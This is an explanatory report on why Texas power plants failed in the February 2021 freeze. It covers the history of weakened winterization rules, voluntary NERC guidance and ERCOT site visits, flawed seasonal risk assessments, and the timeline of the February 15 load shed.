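| 2019 | Have the state's emergency managers identify ways to harden utility facilities | Passed, but exempted facilities of utilities regulated by the PUCT |

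Sylvester Turner, a Houston Democrat, was behind the bill on reserves, the proposal for an elected commissioner and the failed amendment on penalties. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews Texas state agencies, had backed a higher penalty, warning that $25,000 a day "may not be sufficient" for violations that could cause blackouts. State Senator Eddie Lucio Jr., who co-sponsored the 2019 bill, said he did not know why it exempted the utilities.

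None of these measures would have directly required an owner to winterize a plant. Turner's bill on reserves might have led to more plants, but the problem in 2011 was that existing plants did not run. Higher penalties would have needed a winterization rule to enforce. The 2015 bill came closest, since it would have made the PUCT plan for severe weather. Its author, Eric Johnson, said only that it might have prevented the 2021 disaster.

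### Project 2019-06

Cold weather disabled power plants across the south-central United States again in January 2018. In a July 2019 report on the event, FERC and NERC staff found that cold kept causing unplanned outages "despite prior guidance", according to T&D World, and recommended binding standards that would require plant owners to prepare for the cold and tell grid operators what they had done. NERC had set aside a standard six years earlier to give its guideline a chance to work.

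NERC's *Unofficial Comment Form* (2019) records that the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator to the north of ERCOT, then filed a new request, which became Project 2019-06. The first comment period ran from October 4 to November 5, 2019, and drew 42 sets of responses from about 76 companies. A second comment period, in February and March 2020, drew 47 sets from about 97 companies. RTO Insider's *Gen Operators Cool to Winter Preparedness Standard* described "widespread skepticism" among the commenters.

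Many northern utilities objected that their climate made the rule pointless. The Chelan County utility district in Washington State had designed its hydroelectric plants on the Columbia River for hard winters and said the proposed plans and training would only add paperwork. The US Bureau of Reclamation asked NERC to exempt hydroelectric plants and limit the standard to regions that rarely see harsh winters. In a third round of comments, City Utilities of Springfield, Missouri, still objected to "a continent-wide standard to address a very specific regional issue", as NERC's *Comment Report* shows.

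These were good arguments about where a standard should apply, but they were not reasons to reject one for Texas. Chelan County suggested limiting the rule to places where cold weather is unusual. NERC already had a regional standard for ERCOT's generators, which covered frequency.

Others thought existing guidance was enough. AEP, whose employee had chaired the drafting team in 2012, cited NERC's guideline and argued that owners needed room for engineering judgment because plants differ in type, age and location. In NERC's *Comment Report* (2020), AEP called the proposed steps reasonable but opposed making them federal obligations, partly because owners would have to prove compliance. It preferred that regional grid operators work with generators, and wrote that ERCOT "already has a suitable mechanism in place, which has proven itself in practice". But ERCOT's winterization site visits were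 not mandatory, and Texas had not had a freeze as severe as the one in 1989 since the visits began. Federal staff had also just reported that guidance was not preventing outages.

The Northern California Power Agency said winterization was a market issue, because a generator that fails to start when called on already faces financial penalties. It added that a NERC standard would be unfair, since smaller plants outside NERC's rules would avoid the cost. The city utility of Independence, Missouri, likewise wrote that keeping a plant ready was "properly a Market function rather than a Reliability function".

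Part of this view has a legal basis, because the 2005 law does not let NERC set standards for the adequacy of supply or order anyone to build plants. But requiring an owner to protect an existing plant is different from requiring a new one. NERC already had standards for other causes of avoidable outages, and in August 2021 FERC approved a requirement for cold weather plans under the same law.

Several utilities said that NERC's rules already let grid operators demand the information they needed about plants' cold weather limits. This was a fair objection to the reporting half of the proposal. An operator could have used the data to decide which plants to leave out of its calculations, but the data would not have kept any of them running.

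Basin Electric Power Cooperative, a supplier in the northern Plains, argued against starting work on a standard because the proposal would probably be controversial and take years. It said the standard would cover nearly 1,000 generator owners and operators, many of them companies that ran plants "solely for revenue", and that the need to win their approval could produce a standard "with weak requirements that does little to address the issue".

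The final scope covered only parts of the first federal recommendation in the 2019 report, according to NERC's *Standard Authorization Request (SAR)*. The last comment period ended on May 21, 2020. A status table in *RSC Draft Meeting Material* (2020), dated early December, showed no ballot ten weeks before the storm. NERC filed the resulting standards after the storm, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024). Caution persisted even then, and the Standards Committee voted to delay a further cold weather request although a NERC vice president pleaded with it to act, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Standards Committee Delays Action on Cold Weather SAR*.

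### Industry influence and honest doubt

Consumer advocates blame the failure to act in Texas on the industry's power over its regulators. Tim Morstad of AARP Texas, which represents older residents, told The Texas Tribune that the PUCT's staff were "outgunned by armies of power company lawyers and their experts". On ERCOT's board, residential consumers had one seat, while retailers, generators and investor-owned utilities had eight, including alternates. The Tribune also reported that Rick Perry, who as governor appointed the PUCT's commissioners, had received at least $141,000 in campaign contributions from Luminant's former parent company between 2002 and 2009.

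The contributions are weak evidence of influence, since they ended years before the PUCT changed its rule. The change itself is better evidence, because regulators proposed a specific duty, the largest company subject to it objected, and the regulators then reduced the duty to roughly what the company could accept. This does not prove that the commissioners gave in to pressure, since they may have found the technical argument persuasive.

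They also had some reason to think the problem was under control. The grid got through January 2014 without blackouts, and ERCOT concluded that winterization was reducing the number of failures. A senior NERC official told state regulators the next month that the "industry is learning". Quanta Technology, working for the PUCT, had made the market argument before Luminant objected to the rule. Many of the utilities that opposed the federal standard had plants built for the cold, so the standard would have meant more paperwork for them, not spending on heat tracing.

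Doubt about the need for a rule does not explain Luminant's position very well, because Luminant argued against requiring the analysis that the PUCT proposed, which could have shown an unsure owner whether its plants would fail in severe cold. Influence is a poor explanation for the objections from Chelan County, which had no badly protected plants to defend. NERC's process gave objections the same standing whatever the motive, so a hydroelectric operator in Washington State and an owner of gas plants in the South commented on the same request under the same rules.

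## What the voluntary guidance changed between 2013 and 2020

From 2013, NERC relied on a voluntary guideline instead of the winterization standard it had dropped. In Texas, ERCOT and Texas RE added workshops and plant visits, and ERCOT's market rules required owners to sign a yearly declaration about their preparations.

### What the guideline recommended

The first version of NERC's *Generating Unit Winter Weather Readiness*, dated December 2012, is a nine-page collection of industry practices. Its references include a document on winter readiness that five Texas generating companies, including Luminant, produced in April 2011.

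NERC recommended above all that every plant have a written winter procedure. It advised senior managers to make sure the procedure existed, and plant managers to see that staff carried it out, to review the plant's readiness before a severe storm, and to evaluate the procedure after each winter. It also advised staff to identify the equipment whose freezing could trip the unit, prevent it from starting, or reduce its output. NERC listed the usual trouble spots, beginning with the sensing lines and transmitters that had failed in 1989 and 2011.

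| Subject | What the plant should do |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | Finish freeze protection work and relevant repairs before winter |
| Heat tracing | Inspect breakers, fuses and wiring; measure current and voltage if possible; find another way to protect lines where it has failed |
| Insulation | Check it on critical equipment and restore it after any maintenance |
| Wind breaks and heaters | Put up wind barriers where appropriate; make sure heaters work and fasten them so that nobody moves them |
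| Supplies | Stock tarps, portable heaters, extension cords, fuel and chemicals |
| Staffing | Consider round-the-clock staffing in severe weather; arrange meals, lodging and transport |
| Training | Train staff every year, including on the temperature the freeze protection can handle |
| Just before a storm | Check critical equipment against a list, test backup fuel, run emergency generators, consider starting units early |
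| Communication | Confirm to senior managers that preparations are complete; tell the grid operator about lost capacity |
| After a failure | Analyze the cause and share the lessons |

An owner who did all this would have fixed many of the faults that investigators found in 2011. But NERC set no minimum temperature. The guideline called for critical equipment to have "adequate protection to ensure operability during a severe winter weather event", and each owner decided what counted as severe. One owner could prepare for 25°F and another for 0°F, and both could say they followed the guideline. Owners did not have to show their procedures to anyone outside the company, and NERC ruled out using its guidelines to monitor or enforce compliance.

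The drafting team had expected yearly reviews of the guideline, but NERC's practice was to review guidelines every three years (Hackman, 2020, *Winter Weather Preparation 2020 Webinar*). NERC's Operating Committee approved a revision in September 2017 (Henry, 2018, *NERC and Texas RE Update*), and a third version was open for comment in August and September 2020. *Generator Weatherization Workshop* (Henry, 2020) lists the additions, which included finishing winterization before the date of the first local frost.

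### Workshops and site visits

ERCOT and Texas RE held a workshop for plant owners each September. At the 2019 workshop, a supplier of heat tracing cables showed owners how to test them, and engineers from three plants described how their equipment had frozen and what they had changed, according to slides from Texas RE (2019). ERCOT also promoted an online forum in 2014 and asked members to choose user names that did not reveal their company.

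ERCOT began checking plants in the winter of 2011–12. According to FERC and NERC, ERCOT and Texas RE staff typically visited 75 to 80 units a year. They tried to visit each large coal and gas plant at least once every three years, and gave priority to units that had trouble the previous winter. They read the plant's winterization plan and its maintenance records for heat tracing, insulation and instrument air. If something had frozen the previous winter, they inspected it and asked how the owner had protected it since. They left recommendations and scheduled a second visit if they found deficiencies.

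Site visitors checked 97 units in the winter of 2018–19, and the operators of 33 agreed to improve their preparations or records. The next winter, the operators of 23 out of 80 did. These shares may overstate the problem across the fleet, because the visitors chose some units for their past failures. The agreements show that a visit could lead operators to promise improvements without the threat of a penalty.

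ERCOT visited plants to verify that staff were following their plant's own plan. FERC and NERC reported that the visitors found it hard to judge a plan's quality unless the unit had already frozen, so a plant with an undemanding plan could pass easily. In *Texas RE and ERCOT Workshop for Generator Weatherization* (2014), ERCOT's Allgower told owners that some plants still did not know how cold it could get before a unit failed, which FERC and NERC had asked them to determine in 2011. Forty percent of the plants visited in the winter of 2013–14 held no annual training for extreme cold.

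Still, Texas plant owners received more scrutiny than owners in neighbouring grid regions. Neither SPP nor MISO visited plants to check winter preparations, and most plant operators did not answer a voluntary survey SPP sent in 2019. For the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT moved most of its checks to video calls because of the pandemic.

### Declarations and penalties

ERCOT's rules required each owner to file a signed declaration with ERCOT between November 1 and December 1. ERCOT gave the PUCT the names of those who had not filed by January 15. The signer attested that the preparations the plant's own plan required for critical equipment "are complete or will be completed". An owner with unfinished work could sign and attach a list of that work and a schedule for it.

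For the winter of 2020–21, 147 of the 153 owners and operators that FERC and NERC surveyed in ERCOT had filed. Seven reported unfinished work on 18 gas-fired units, including heat tracing repairs and insulation for sensing lines, and some did not expect to finish until December 23. FERC and NERC saw no sign of meaningful follow-up after the December 1 deadline. They also noted that a plant could complete its plan and still fail in extreme cold.

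In 2018 the PUCT fined three companies a total of $25,000 for missing a deadline. The state utilities code allowed a fine that large for a single violation. The PUCT said it had never penalized a generator for failing to prepare. It fined Luminant after the 2011 freeze for not delivering power. An owner could therefore be fined for missing a deadline or not delivering power, but not for broken heat tracing that had not yet caused a failure.

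### January 2014

The guideline's first serious test came on January 6, 2014, ten months after NERC approved it. By 6:52 a.m., trips, derates and failed starts had taken 9,355 MW from the grid. In its *Final Report* (2014), ERCOT attributed 3,541 MW of that to the weather. Frozen instruments were the most frequently cited problem, according to CBS News' *Cold Snap Knocked State Generators Offline*. Other units were short of gas or had reached their emission limits. Demand was also about 2,400 MW higher than ERCOT had forecast the evening before.

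Reserves fell to 1,344 MW, well below the 2,300 MW emergency threshold. ERCOT called on customers who had agreed to interruptions to cut about 1,700 MW of demand, and appealed to the public to save power. Mexico supplied 300 MW, and SPP had none to spare. The emergency ended at 9:12 a.m. without involuntary power cuts.

Luminant's plants were among those that failed. Within days, ERCOT visited five plants where equipment had frozen, and Allgower described them without naming the owners. At one, a faulty switch had left a third of the heat tracing circuits for critical equipment without power. At another, transmitters on the side of the boiler facing the wind were unprotected. At another plant, many of the same parts froze as in February 2011, and ERCOT raised this with the company's executives.

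ERCOT presented the day as a sign that winterization was working, but its own report showed that the weather was milder than on February 2, 2011. At 7 a.m. Dallas was one degree warmer than at the same hour in 2011, Houston was six degrees warmer and San Antonio eight, and the wind was lighter. Some of the improvement since 2011 was therefore due to the weather.

NERC's review, published that September, covered a much larger area, from Texas to the East Coast. Power Magazine reported that the cold had caused the loss of about 19,500 MW of generating capacity, more than 17,700 MW of it because equipment froze. NERC found that many units had failed at temperatures below those they were built for, even though owners had improved their preparations since 2011. The Texas Tribune counted 62 examples of equipment failure in the review.

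NERC recommended that owners follow the guideline, prevent failures within their units' design temperatures, and determine whether the units needed modifications. The last recommendation was more useful than the first, because an owner could carry out every maintenance item in the guideline and still have a plant that could not run at 10°F. But NERC again left the decision to the owner.

### January 2018

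Four years later, ERCOT's result looked much better. ERCOT's figures below, from the 2018 workshop where Henry spoke, cover the coldest days of the previous eight years.

| | Feb. 2, 2011 | Jan. 6, 2014 | Jan. 7, 2017 | Jan. 17, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas temperature | 13°F | 15°F | 14°F | 13°F |
| Dallas wind | 20 mph | 9 mph | 6 mph | 5 mph |
| Hours at or below freezing in Dallas | 24 | 22 | 19 | 19 |
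| Capacity lost to frozen equipment | 8,000 MW | 3,541 MW | 1,775 MW | 961 MW |
| State of the grid | Load shed | Emergency, no load shed | Normal | Normal |

On January 17, 2018, Dallas was as cold as it had been in February 2011 and demand set a winter record of 65,750 MW, but ERCOT lost less than 1,000 MW to frozen equipment. This is the best evidence that the workshops and visits helped. Owners had had seven years to act on the lessons of 2011, and ERCOT had used its visits to push them to do so.

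The comparison has weaknesses, though. The wind in Dallas was only a quarter as strong as in 2011, San Antonio spent 12 hours at or below freezing instead of 24, and Midland, in West Texas, recorded 28°F instead of 6°F. ERCOT's figures are also not fully consistent, since the 3,541 MW for 2014 covered all weather-related losses, while FERC and NERC attributed 13,924 MW to frozen instruments over the first two days of February 2011. The losses did not fall steadily either. Frozen instruments took out 2,836 MW on December 19, 2016, which was not among the four coldest days.

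Some of the causes ERCOT listed for January 2018 were also familiar, including a tripped circuit breaker in a heat tracing panel, a transmitter cabinet whose heater did not work, and a sensing line with missing insulation.

The same cold spell caused an emergency to the north and east. At the worst point, 15,600 MW of generating capacity was unavailable across the south-central United States. MISO and SPP avoided cutting off customers, but MISO calculated that it would have had to do so if it had lost its largest unit. In their 2019 report, FERC and NERC attributed the event to a failure to winterize plants properly, with gas supply problems contributing. Gas-fired units made up at least 70 percent of the unplanned outages and derates. FERC and NERC recommended binding standards, more outreach to plant owners, and market rules where appropriate.

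### What advice could and could not do

Some owners invested heavily in winterization. In January 2014, Lamar Power Plant lost 550 MW for four hours, which cost $2.2 million, because a contractor had installed heat tracing incorrectly. By 2019, when Luminant owned the plant, it had new heat tracing panels with alarms in the control room, heated enclosures for exposed transmitters, and a contractor who audited every circuit each August. Managers checked that staff had signed off each task. Tenaska's Kiamichi plant added winterization to its annual budget after its instruments froze repeatedly. Temple Power Station put temperature sensors in its transmitter boxes, at an estimated cost of $62,000 for 320 sensors.

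The owners who spoke at workshops were probably more diligent than average, and many had acted only after their own equipment failed. One unit at Calpine's Deer Park plant tripped on January 17, 2018, even though staff had finished their winter checks and the temperature was 24°F, above the design limit of 20°F. The plant then added the part responsible to its list of critical components. The PUCT's rule covered only known failure points, so it could not have required Deer Park to protect that part beforehand.

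A plant that kept running in one freeze could still fail in a later one. The Twin Oaks coal plant kept running on February 2, 2011, despite 24 hours below freezing and winds of 26 mph. On December 19, 2016, it lost a unit after nine hours below freezing and winds of 12 mph, because a heat tracing connection had corroded. Among other changes, ERCOT recommended replacing "may perform" with "shall perform" throughout the plant's winter plan.

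Corrosion of this kind is common. Allgower reported that plants auditing their heat tracing every year found 10 to 15 percent of it had failed. If failures continued at that rate and nobody repaired them, about half the circuits would fail within five years. Yet only 27 percent of the plant owners and operators in ERCOT had changed their winterization plans in the three years before the 2021 storm, compared with 43 percent in MISO.

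The advice also did not produce a common target for new plants. The two blocks at Temple opened in 2014 and 2015, after FERC and NERC had recommended designing new plants for the lowest temperature on record nearby. The station's heat tracing was designed for 15°F with a 15 mph wind, but Dallas had been colder and windier than that in February 2011. The site could have passed every check of its own plan and still been unprotected against a repeat of the 2011 freeze.

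Mild cold spells could not expose such a gap. A unit protected only down to 15°F performs the same at 20°F as one that can run at 0°F, and many units with similar limits may fail together once the temperature drops far enough. The ratio of one winter's generation losses to another's therefore depends on the weather as well as on how well the plants were protected. At the September 2020 workshop, ERCOT told owners that recent history had shown that each extreme cold spell would trip or derate "a small amount of generation". That history included no day as cold as those in December 1989.

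## How planners and plant owners judged the risk of a severe freeze

ERCOT was as confident in its published forecast for the winter of 2020–21 as it had been at that September's workshop.

### The seasonal assessment

ERCOT publishes a Seasonal Assessment of Resource Adequacy before each season. According to Quanta Technology, the report was one of the reforms that followed the 2011 blackouts, and its new feature was testing the forecast under worse conditions. ERCOT's *Resource Adequacy* (2020) describes it as an early indicator of the risk that reserves will run too low at the seasonal peak. The report used the emergency threshold of 2,300 MW to mark when reserves were too low. ERCOT did not intend it to predict blackouts or estimate the likelihood of any scenario.

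For this calculation, ERCOT adds up the capacity it expects from every plant at the peak, counting wind farms at a fraction of their full capacity. It then subtracts the forecast peak demand and an allowance for plants that are out of service.

For the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT expected 82,513 MW of capacity and peak demand of 57,699 MW in normal weather. NERC's *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020) puts that peak 7.3 percent below the forecast for the previous winter. It was also about 8,000 MW below the winter record set in January 2018. ERCOT's extreme forecast was 67,208 MW, and it estimated a 10 percent chance that demand would exceed that level.

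| Scenario for winter 2020–21 | Peak demand | Reserves left |
|---|---|---|
| Normal peak, typical outages | 57,699 MW | 16,198 MW |
| Normal peak, typical outages, very little wind | 57,699 MW | 10,919 MW |
| Extreme peak, typical outages | 67,208 MW | 5,892 MW |
| Extreme peak, extreme outages | 67,208 MW | 1,352 MW |
| Extreme peak, extreme outages, very little wind (not in ERCOT's report) | 67,208 MW | 3,927 MW short |

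ERCOT's fourth scenario fell below the warning line, which showed that an emergency was possible. But ERCOT never combined low wind with extreme demand and extreme outages in one scenario. FERC and NERC did so after the storm and found a shortage. In the fall before the storm, MISO had presented a shortage of 5,591 MW in its own worst case.

ERCOT's public message was more reassuring. Pete Warnken, its manager of resource adequacy, said it studied "a range of normal to extreme scenarios" (San Marcos Corridor News, *ERCOT Analyzes Electric Supply For Upcoming Fall And Winter Seasons*, 2020). S&P Global summed up the final report in its headline, *ERCOT expects sufficient resources for the coming winter and spring* (2020). NERC was a little more cautious, rating the installed capacity adequate but highlighting ERCOT and MISO for heightened risk from extreme weather.

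In February 2021, ERCOT's extreme planning scenario underestimated both demand and generation outages. FERC and NERC estimate that demand would have reached 76,819 MW on February 15 if ERCOT had not cut customers off, about 9,600 MW above the extreme forecast. Unavailable generation averaged 34,000 MW for more than two days, against 13,953 MW in the extreme scenario, so the error on outages was about twice the error on demand. Wind output, however, averaged 3,100 MW while customers were without power, more than the 1,791 MW in ERCOT's low-wind scenario, although it fell to about 500 MW at one point.

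### Plants that fail together

ERCOT's allowance for outages suited ordinary breakdowns, such as a pump failing at one plant and a valve sticking at another. These happen for unrelated reasons, so most of the fleet is running on any given day. But severe cold reaches hundreds of plants within hours and can stop many of them for the same reason.

Suppose a grid has ten plants of equal size, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing at the winter peak. The grid can lose three of them and still serve everyone. If the plants fail independently, the chance of losing four or more is 1.3 percent.

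Now suppose one winter peak in ten comes during a severe freeze, when each plant has a 55 percent chance of failing. At the other nine peaks, the chance is 5 percent. Averaged over all peaks, each plant still has a 10 percent chance of failing.

| | Independent failures | Shared cold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of plants lost at the peak | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing four or more | 1.3% | 9.1% |
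| Chance of losing six or more | 0.015% | 5.0% |

The average loss is the same in both columns, so a planner can't use it to tell which kind of grid this is. The problem is worse if the records come only from mild winters. The planner would then see plants failing 5 percent of the time and put the chance of losing four or more at about one in 1,000, when the true figure would be one in 11.

ERCOT's allowances for plant outages were totals for the whole fleet, so they included any failures that happened together. But its typical allowance of 8,616 MW came from weekday mornings in the three previous winters, which included the January 2018 cold spell and nothing as damaging as 2011. ERCOT described its extreme allowance of 13,953 MW as the 95th percentile of expected outages. That was less than the 14,702 MW the grid had lost at the worst moment in 2011, not counting units already out for scheduled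 work.

Cold also raises demand while it shuts down plants. Many southern homes have electric heating, and when it gets cold enough outside, backup heating coils switch on and use much more power. FERC and NERC found that ERCOT, MISO and SPP had all based their normal and extreme forecasts on the same run of mostly mild winters, which had few days that cold. They recommended basing the extreme forecast only on winters with severe cold.

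Fuel was another shared weakness. NERC's winter margins counted gas plants at full capacity even if they had no firm contract for gas or pipeline space. SPP had counted on 29,965 MW of gas-fired capacity that winter, and at the worst point fuel problems made more than half of it unavailable.

### How rare the cold was

FERC and NERC compared the February 2021 storm with four earlier freezes. Temperatures in 2021 were 40 to 50°F below average, against 17 to 36°F below in 2011 and 12 to 28°F below in 2018. The 1983 and 1989 freezes were much closer to the 2021 storm in temperature.

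| | December 1983 | December 1989 | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature | 5°F at Dallas–Fort Worth | 7°F in Houston | 10°F in Houston |
| Duration | 12.3 days below freezing at Dallas–Fort Worth, 5 in Houston | 14 nights below freezing in Houston over two to three weeks | 6 days and 20 hours below freezing |
| Snow and ice | More than 8 inches of snow in north Texas | Very little | Three waves of snow and freezing rain in a week |
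| Average wind on the coldest day | Dallas 19 mph, Houston 13 mph | Dallas 16 mph, Houston 13 mph | Dallas 7 mph, Houston 19 mph |

Temperatures in 2021 were extreme but had been matched before. Houston was colder in 1989, which FERC and NERC call the coldest winter on record there. The sources disagree about Dallas. FERC and NERC list a 2021 low of 8°F, well above the figure in Zarnikau's comparison.

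The cold lasted longer in Dallas in 1983 than FERC and NERC report for 2021, though they do not say where they measured the 2021 figure. Duration matters because insulation only slows heat loss, so a pipe that survives one night may freeze on the third.

The 2021 freeze affected an unusually large area. FERC and NERC found it most similar to the 1983 freeze, because in both cases several cold fronts covered a wide part of the country.

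The same weather also does more harm than it used to, because the grid serves many more people and businesses. Estimated demand for 2021 was twice the peak of the 1989 freeze, so ERCOT needed about twice as much working generation. Each percentage point of the fleet that failed took more megawatts offline.

FERC and NERC chose the five freezes in this comparison for their severity and went back only to 1983. The list shows that 2021 had precedents, but it can't show how often such freezes occur.

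### Three blackouts in 33 years

A simpler estimate counts the blackouts. Cold forced ERCOT to shed load across its system in 1989, 2011 and 2021. That is three events in the 33 years from 1989 through 2021, or one every eleven years on average. If every year has the same 1 in 11 chance, the chance of at least one event in ten years is 1 − (10/11)<sup>10</sup>, or 61 percent.

This count starts and ends with a blackout, which pushes the rate up. At the end of 2020, a planner could have counted only two events in 32 years, which gives a 1 in 16 chance each year and a 48 percent chance over ten years.

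Three events give only a rough estimate of how often such events occur. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from one event in 53 years to one in less than four years, which implies a 17 to 93 percent chance of at least one in a decade. The calculation also assumes the same risk every year, although demand doubled over the period and many plants lost the ability to burn oil. It ignores the size of each event, although the power cuts of 2021 were about twelve times as large as those of 1989.

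Even at the low end of the range, one event in 53 years, a power plant that runs for 30 years has a 43 percent chance of facing at least one.

### Why the risk looked small

Planners in Texas mostly worried about summer. The record demand before the storm was 74,820 MW, on August 12, 2019, and ERCOT's normal winter forecast was less than 80 percent of that. A fleet large enough for August therefore seemed more than large enough for January. NERC put ERCOT's winter reserve margin, the share by which expected capacity exceeds forecast demand, at 49.8 percent, against a reference level of 13.8 percent. But the margin included the capacity of plants that could freeze. Without load shedding, demand in February 2021 would have passed the summer record.

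Other grid operators had the same habit. MISO calculated the uncertainty in its winter forecast from summer peaks, and SPP added 5 percent to its normal winter forecast. In Texas, ERCOT had a tool that screened for drought risk to power plants 6 to 18 months ahead, but its list of planning documents for 2020 included no equivalent for freezing.

Plant owners also forgot past freezes, as FERC and NERC had concluded in 2011. Quanta Technology thought that making winter preparation a permanent routine at plants might be "the ultimate best practice". A routine can continue after an engineer who remembers the last freeze retires or a new company buys the plant.

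By 2021 many plants still lacked winterization provisions. A third of the owners and operators whom federal staff surveyed after the January 2018 cold spell had none. After the 2021 storm, 14 percent of the generating units in ERCOT gave investigators no information about training their operators for winter.

Near misses added to the false confidence. ERCOT came through January 2014 and January 2018 without forced blackouts, partly because the weather was milder than in 2011. It then estimated typical outages from the winters of 2017–18 to 2019–20, none of which had a blackout. Good winters therefore lowered the outage forecast for the next one, regardless of why they had gone well.

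An owner who expects a hot summer every year and a hard freeze only once in ten or more years has good reason to design for heat and leave the boilers outdoors. But FERC and NERC note that enclosed northern plants generally have air inlets and roof fans to cool the building in summer. The main objection to enclosing Texas plants this way is cost. When FERC and NERC advised in 2011 that plants be designed for record cold, they also exempted those built only for summer peaks.

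### Whether anyone could have designed for 2021

The argument that planners and owners could not reasonably have prepared for this storm has some merit. None of the four earlier freezes combined such low temperatures with three waves of ice and snow over such a wide area. The 1989 freeze, the usual benchmark for cold, was dry. Texas had almost no wind turbines in the 1980s, so planners could not learn from that decade's freezes how ice on the blades would affect the grid. ERCOT also had little basis for predicting that 34,000 MW would be unavailable for two days.

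The argument is weaker for individual plants. An owner only had to foresee the conditions that freeze a pipe, mainly low temperature, wind and time, not the whole storm. Houston was colder in 1989 than in 2021, and Dallas was about as cold in 1989 and stayed below freezing longer in 1983. Wind in Houston was the main condition without such a precedent. A plant that followed the 2011 advice on record cold would have been prepared for nearly all of the cold in 2021. Many of the units that failed did so at temperatures above the minimum their owners said they could withstand.

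It is weaker for ERCOT too, because the 2011 freeze alone would have exposed the problem. About a third of the fleet was unavailable at the lowest point that February. Taking a third off the capacity ERCOT expected for the winter of 2020–21 leaves about 55,000 MW, roughly 2,700 MW short of the normal peak and 12,200 MW short of the extreme one. The comparison is rough, since the mix of plants had changed and owners had made some repairs. But ERCOT could have made it with a figure that federal investigators had published nine years earlier.

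FERC and NERC rejected the idea that the 2011 and 2021 freezes were "black swan events", meaning rare shocks that nobody can predict. The freezes of 1983 and 1989 were enough to support their case, but they also warned that severe cold would become more common, citing a 2021 study in *Science* led by Judah Cohen.

After the storm, ERCOT began to include low-probability, high-impact cases in its seasonal assessments, according to T&D World's *ERCOT Predicts Record Texas Electricity Demand for Summer*. The highest demand scenario in its next winter assessment, in November 2021, was 72,772 MW (S&P Global, 2021). That was about 4,000 MW less than Texans would have used that February if the power had stayed on.

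## How the power plants and gas supply failed in February 2021

ERCOT's seasonal assessment had been far too optimistic, but its short-term forecasts were good. On January 28 its meteorologist began warning colleagues that mid-February could be as cold as the 2011 freeze, and on February 8 called the outlook "the most challenging, worrisome forecast since I joined ERCOT". According to FERC and NERC, ERCOT's forecast of peak demand for February 15 was 9 percent too low five days ahead and almost exactly right the day before.

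### Early losses of wind and gas

From February 8, ERCOT told plant operators to review their fuel supplies, carry out their winterization procedures and consider postponing maintenance. It also cancelled 75 planned outages at 53 generating units. Even so, 13,712 MW of capacity was unavailable when the cold arrived, mostly because of unplanned outages. FERC and NERC count these losses in nameplate capacity, the most a plant can produce. Wind farms usually produce much less than this.

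Wind farms failed first. On February 10, freezing rain coated turbine blades, and wind farms with a combined nameplate capacity of 8,900 MW stopped or reduced their output. They stayed offline until the ice melted late the following week.

Gas production in Texas and Oklahoma began to fall around February 7, as wells froze and some owners shut theirs to protect the equipment. UT Austin's *New Data on February Texas Blackouts Reveals Unprecedented Impact* also reports that the failures began in the Permian Basin days before the blackouts. On February 10, the pipeline company Atmos told ERCOT that, starting February 12, it would cut off gas to the power plants it supplied. By the end of February 13, fuel shortages had taken more than 4,000 MW off the ERCOT grid.

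ERCOT still met demand all week, though by a shrinking margin. On February 12, demand reached 97 percent of the winter record, and ERCOT warned the PUCT that it might have to declare an emergency. On the evening of February 14, with every available unit running, the plants met a new winter record demand of 69,871 MW.

### The night of February 14–15

Around 10 p.m., plants began failing much faster. Over about three hours ERCOT lost another 6,000 MW, more than half of it to freezing. Just after midnight its reserves fell below 2,300 MW and it declared an emergency.

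ERCOT first called on customers who had agreed to use less power. This lowered demand but used up reserves, because customers who had already disconnected could not do so again when the next plant failed. The generators still running had almost no spare capacity. At 1:18 a.m. a unit producing only 133 MW tripped, and the frequency fell by 0.031 Hz within seconds. Two minutes later ERCOT ordered the first load shed.

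| Time, February 15 | Event | Frequency | Total load shed ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 a.m. | ERCOT declares an emergency | 59.958 Hz | None |
| 1:20 a.m. | First load shed | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | Second order, as more plants fail | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:51 a.m. | Nine-minute countdown starts | Below 59.4 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:54 a.m. | Lowest point | 59.304 Hz | 5,000 MW |
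| 1:55 a.m. | Countdown stops | 59.401 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:02 a.m. | Frequency back to normal | Above 60 Hz | 10,500 MW |

The first 1,000 MW of power cuts briefly restored the frequency to 60 Hz. Then, between 1:44 and 1:49 a.m., five units producing 1,712 MW tripped or ran down to zero, and the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation. It stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

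The grid's frequency also came within 0.004 Hz of 59.3 Hz, the level that triggers the first automatic cut in demand. A few relays did operate, disconnecting 276 MW. A larger automatic cut might have raised the frequency, but FERC and NERC warned that it could also have pushed the frequency too high or caused high voltages that tripped more plants.

The frequency was stable again by 2:30 a.m., but plants kept failing. Unavailable capacity in ERCOT peaked at 47,744 MW early that afternoon, 39 percent of the installed total. Load shed peaked at 20,000 MW that evening. To cut that much, local companies had to use some circuits normally reserved for the automatic relays, which left the grid with less protection against another sudden drop in frequency. ERCOT ordered the last customers reconnected just before midnight on February 17, almost three days after the first cut. Ice damage kept some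 without power for longer.

### What stopped the plants

The joint federal report of November 2021 covers ERCOT, SPP and the southern part of MISO, where 1,045 generating units had 4,124 outages, derates or failed starts between February 8 and 20. Many units failed more than once, sometimes for different reasons.

Freezing caused 44.2 percent of these failures, fuel problems caused 31.4 percent, and mechanical or electrical faults caused 21 percent. The mechanical and electrical faults became more frequent as the temperature fell, so cold probably contributed to many of them, although FERC and NERC could not trace its effect as clearly as with a frozen pipe. News reports and policy papers often apply these regional percentages to Texas, but the ERCOT figures differ.

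| | Whole region | ERCOT only |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caused by freezing | 44.2% | About 48% |
| Gas-fired units that lost output for lack of gas | 357 | 185 |
| Units without a winterization plan | 78 | 26 |
| Most capacity unavailable | 95,828 MW | 47,744 MW |
| Largest load shed | 23,418 MW | 20,000 MW |

The regional totals for capacity and load shed add up each grid's worst moment, and these moments came at different times.

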